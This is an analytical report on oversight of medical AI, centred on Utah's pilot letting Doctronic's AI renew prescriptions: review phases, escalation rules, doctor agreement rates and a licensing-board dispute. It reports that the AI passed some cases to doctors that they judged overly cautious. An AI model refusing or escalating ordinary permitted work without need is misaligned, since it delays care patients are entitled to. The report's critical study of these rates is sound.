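Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, supports the trade and planned to say so in a comment. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. It also points out that early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest here, but its first argument is sound, especially for rare errors.

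Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous error once in 2,000 conversations. A study of 1,000 conversations would have about a 61% chance of including no errors. The developer would need about 6,000 conversations for a 95% chance of observing at least one. After release, at 10,000 conversations a day, there would soon be enough errors to study, but they would affect about five patients a day. If clinicians reviewed a random 1% of conversations and recognized every error, they would find one every 20 days on average, by which time about 100 patients would have received dangerous answers.

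Monitoring can therefore reveal problems that a study misses, but patients may be harmed before it does. I think that risk is reasonable for a device that explains readings and can do little harm. The maker of a device that adjusts insulin should first release it to a small number of patients and have clinicians review every conversation. It should also have to agree in advance on an error rate at which it will withdraw the device.

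A monitoring plan also has to cover changes made by the supplier. The FDA suggests that a device maker could rerun the original tests on the changed device, possibly under a change control plan agreed in advance. It also proposes a voluntary, confidential file in which a foundation model's developer would tell the agency about the model's training data, its known failures and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing its contents. The file would help the FDA, but the agency acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A contract that requires a fixed model version and advance notice of changes may be more useful to a device maker.

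### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah already lets a generative AI system renew prescriptions. Under a 2024 law, the state can suspend some of its rules for companies testing AI, and it has done so for Doctronic, the online health company behind the system. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state agrees not to penalize Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. Injured patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

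The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The agreement lists about 190 permitted drugs, including statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances and injectables.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a network that records dispensed prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the software assesses a renewal as appropriate, it sends a pharmacy the prescription, marked as coming from an AI.

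The software must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, other information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement doesn't define "too complex", so outsiders can't check whether the software applies that trigger correctly.

If the software can't confirm who a patient is or read the prescription, it gives the patient an apology and an email address for technical support instead of sending them to a doctor by default. A patient with a smudged label could run out of heart medication while waiting for a reply. The equivalent for IDx-DR is an ungradable retinal photograph, and its instructions require a new test or a referral in that case.

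Doctors' review decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts differ. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions per drug class. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

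With about 190 drugs, a sample of 250 patients averages little more than one patient per drug. Even if doctors found no serious error among the 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (using the usual approximation of 3 divided by the number of cases). If they found none among 1,250 patients, the upper limit would be about 0.24%.

Doctronic must report monthly on how many renewals the AI approved and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". It does not have to follow up with patients after a renewal, so it may never learn that someone went to hospital with bleeding. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them. The state can end the pilot at any time.

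Doctronic calls its product a "multi-agent AI system" and doesn't name the language model behind it. The agreement doesn't require the 250 reviews to start again if that model changes, so the evidence from phase 1 could describe a different system from the one in use by phase 3.

### What Doctronic's results measure

In its proposal, Doctronic cites its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its main diagnosis matched in 81%. Both founders are among the study's authors. One of them told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but a study of 500 visits cannot show that. The study also tested the AI on new complaints rather than prescription renewals, which depend on noticing what has changed since the last prescription.

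The results from the pilot's first five months are more relevant. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages. Assuming that the doctors' verdicts on escalated cases hold for all such cases, the percentages work out as follows for 100 requests.

| | Of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Only a second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Neither agreed | 2 |
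| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28 |
| Doctor thought this was right | 19 |
| Doctor thought it was overly cautious | 9 |

These figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Counting a case as correct if either the first or a second doctor agreed raises this to 97%. That measure is lenient, because if two doctors each objected to a random 9% of cases, at least one would still approve about 99%. A fairer test would also have second doctors review cases that the first approved.

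More importantly, the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a fall or a new painkiller, the doctor might miss it too and approve the renewal, and this shared mistake would count as agreement. The pilot's terms also don't require doctors to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate further. In a letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians similarly objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

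Doctronic says it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the cases where it was overly cautious. That would save some patients a delay, but it could also let through cases that needed a doctor. The results don't show how many, so Doctronic should run the altered system on the earlier cases before using it.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a more cautious account than the company's. On its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office writes that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to it. In analyses that Doctronic supplied, the reported disagreements between the AI and doctors carried no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office considers harm to typical users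 unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Clinicians still had to approve all renewals, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be without their approval.

### The dispute over missing records

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argue that a renewal is a medical decision because the doctor has to consider whether the dose, the side effects and the drug itself are still right. The state refused. Officials reply in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and they invite the board to examine the data. This reply answers the board's concern about phase 1 but not about phase 3.

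Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their blood tests, blood pressure or hospital notes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed this gap in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or offer a free video visit before any renewal, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage this and record why patients decline. A strict rule could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, who may need the service most. The office adds that pharmacists can already give emergency refills without seeing the full record, and that busy clinics often approve renewals after little review.

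These are fair points about current practice, but the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and an emergency department can examine them. The office also accepts that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

The office's main defense is that the drug list already leaves out medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring. The rest of its memo undermines this. The office mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, and it also mentions thyroid tests, which doctors use to adjust levothyroxine. Both drugs are on the list. The office then proposes new limits for several other permitted drugs.

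| Drug | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, stroke-like symptoms, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill; any "yes" goes to a doctor. First refill limited to 30 days, a doctor's visit at about 90 days, then twice a year, with current blood tests |
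| Prednisone and methylprednisolone | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at 60 days, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

These limits are much better operating conditions than "clinical complexity". A program can count 90 days or check for a blood test without interpreting a conversation, and an inspector can verify that it did. The bleeding questions still depend on the patient's answers, but a fixed rule determines what happens after a "yes". The proposals also show that a single drug list grouped together drugs with very different risks. Renewing vitamin D and renewing a blood thinner are far apart on the FDA's scale of consequences, so they shouldn't need the same number of supervised cases before doctors reduce their oversight.

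The office also proposes changing Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review had reported that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a doctor's standard. A patient could hardly have relied on that insurance if the company had enforced its terms.

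Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase, and state officials had set up a working group with the medical board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.
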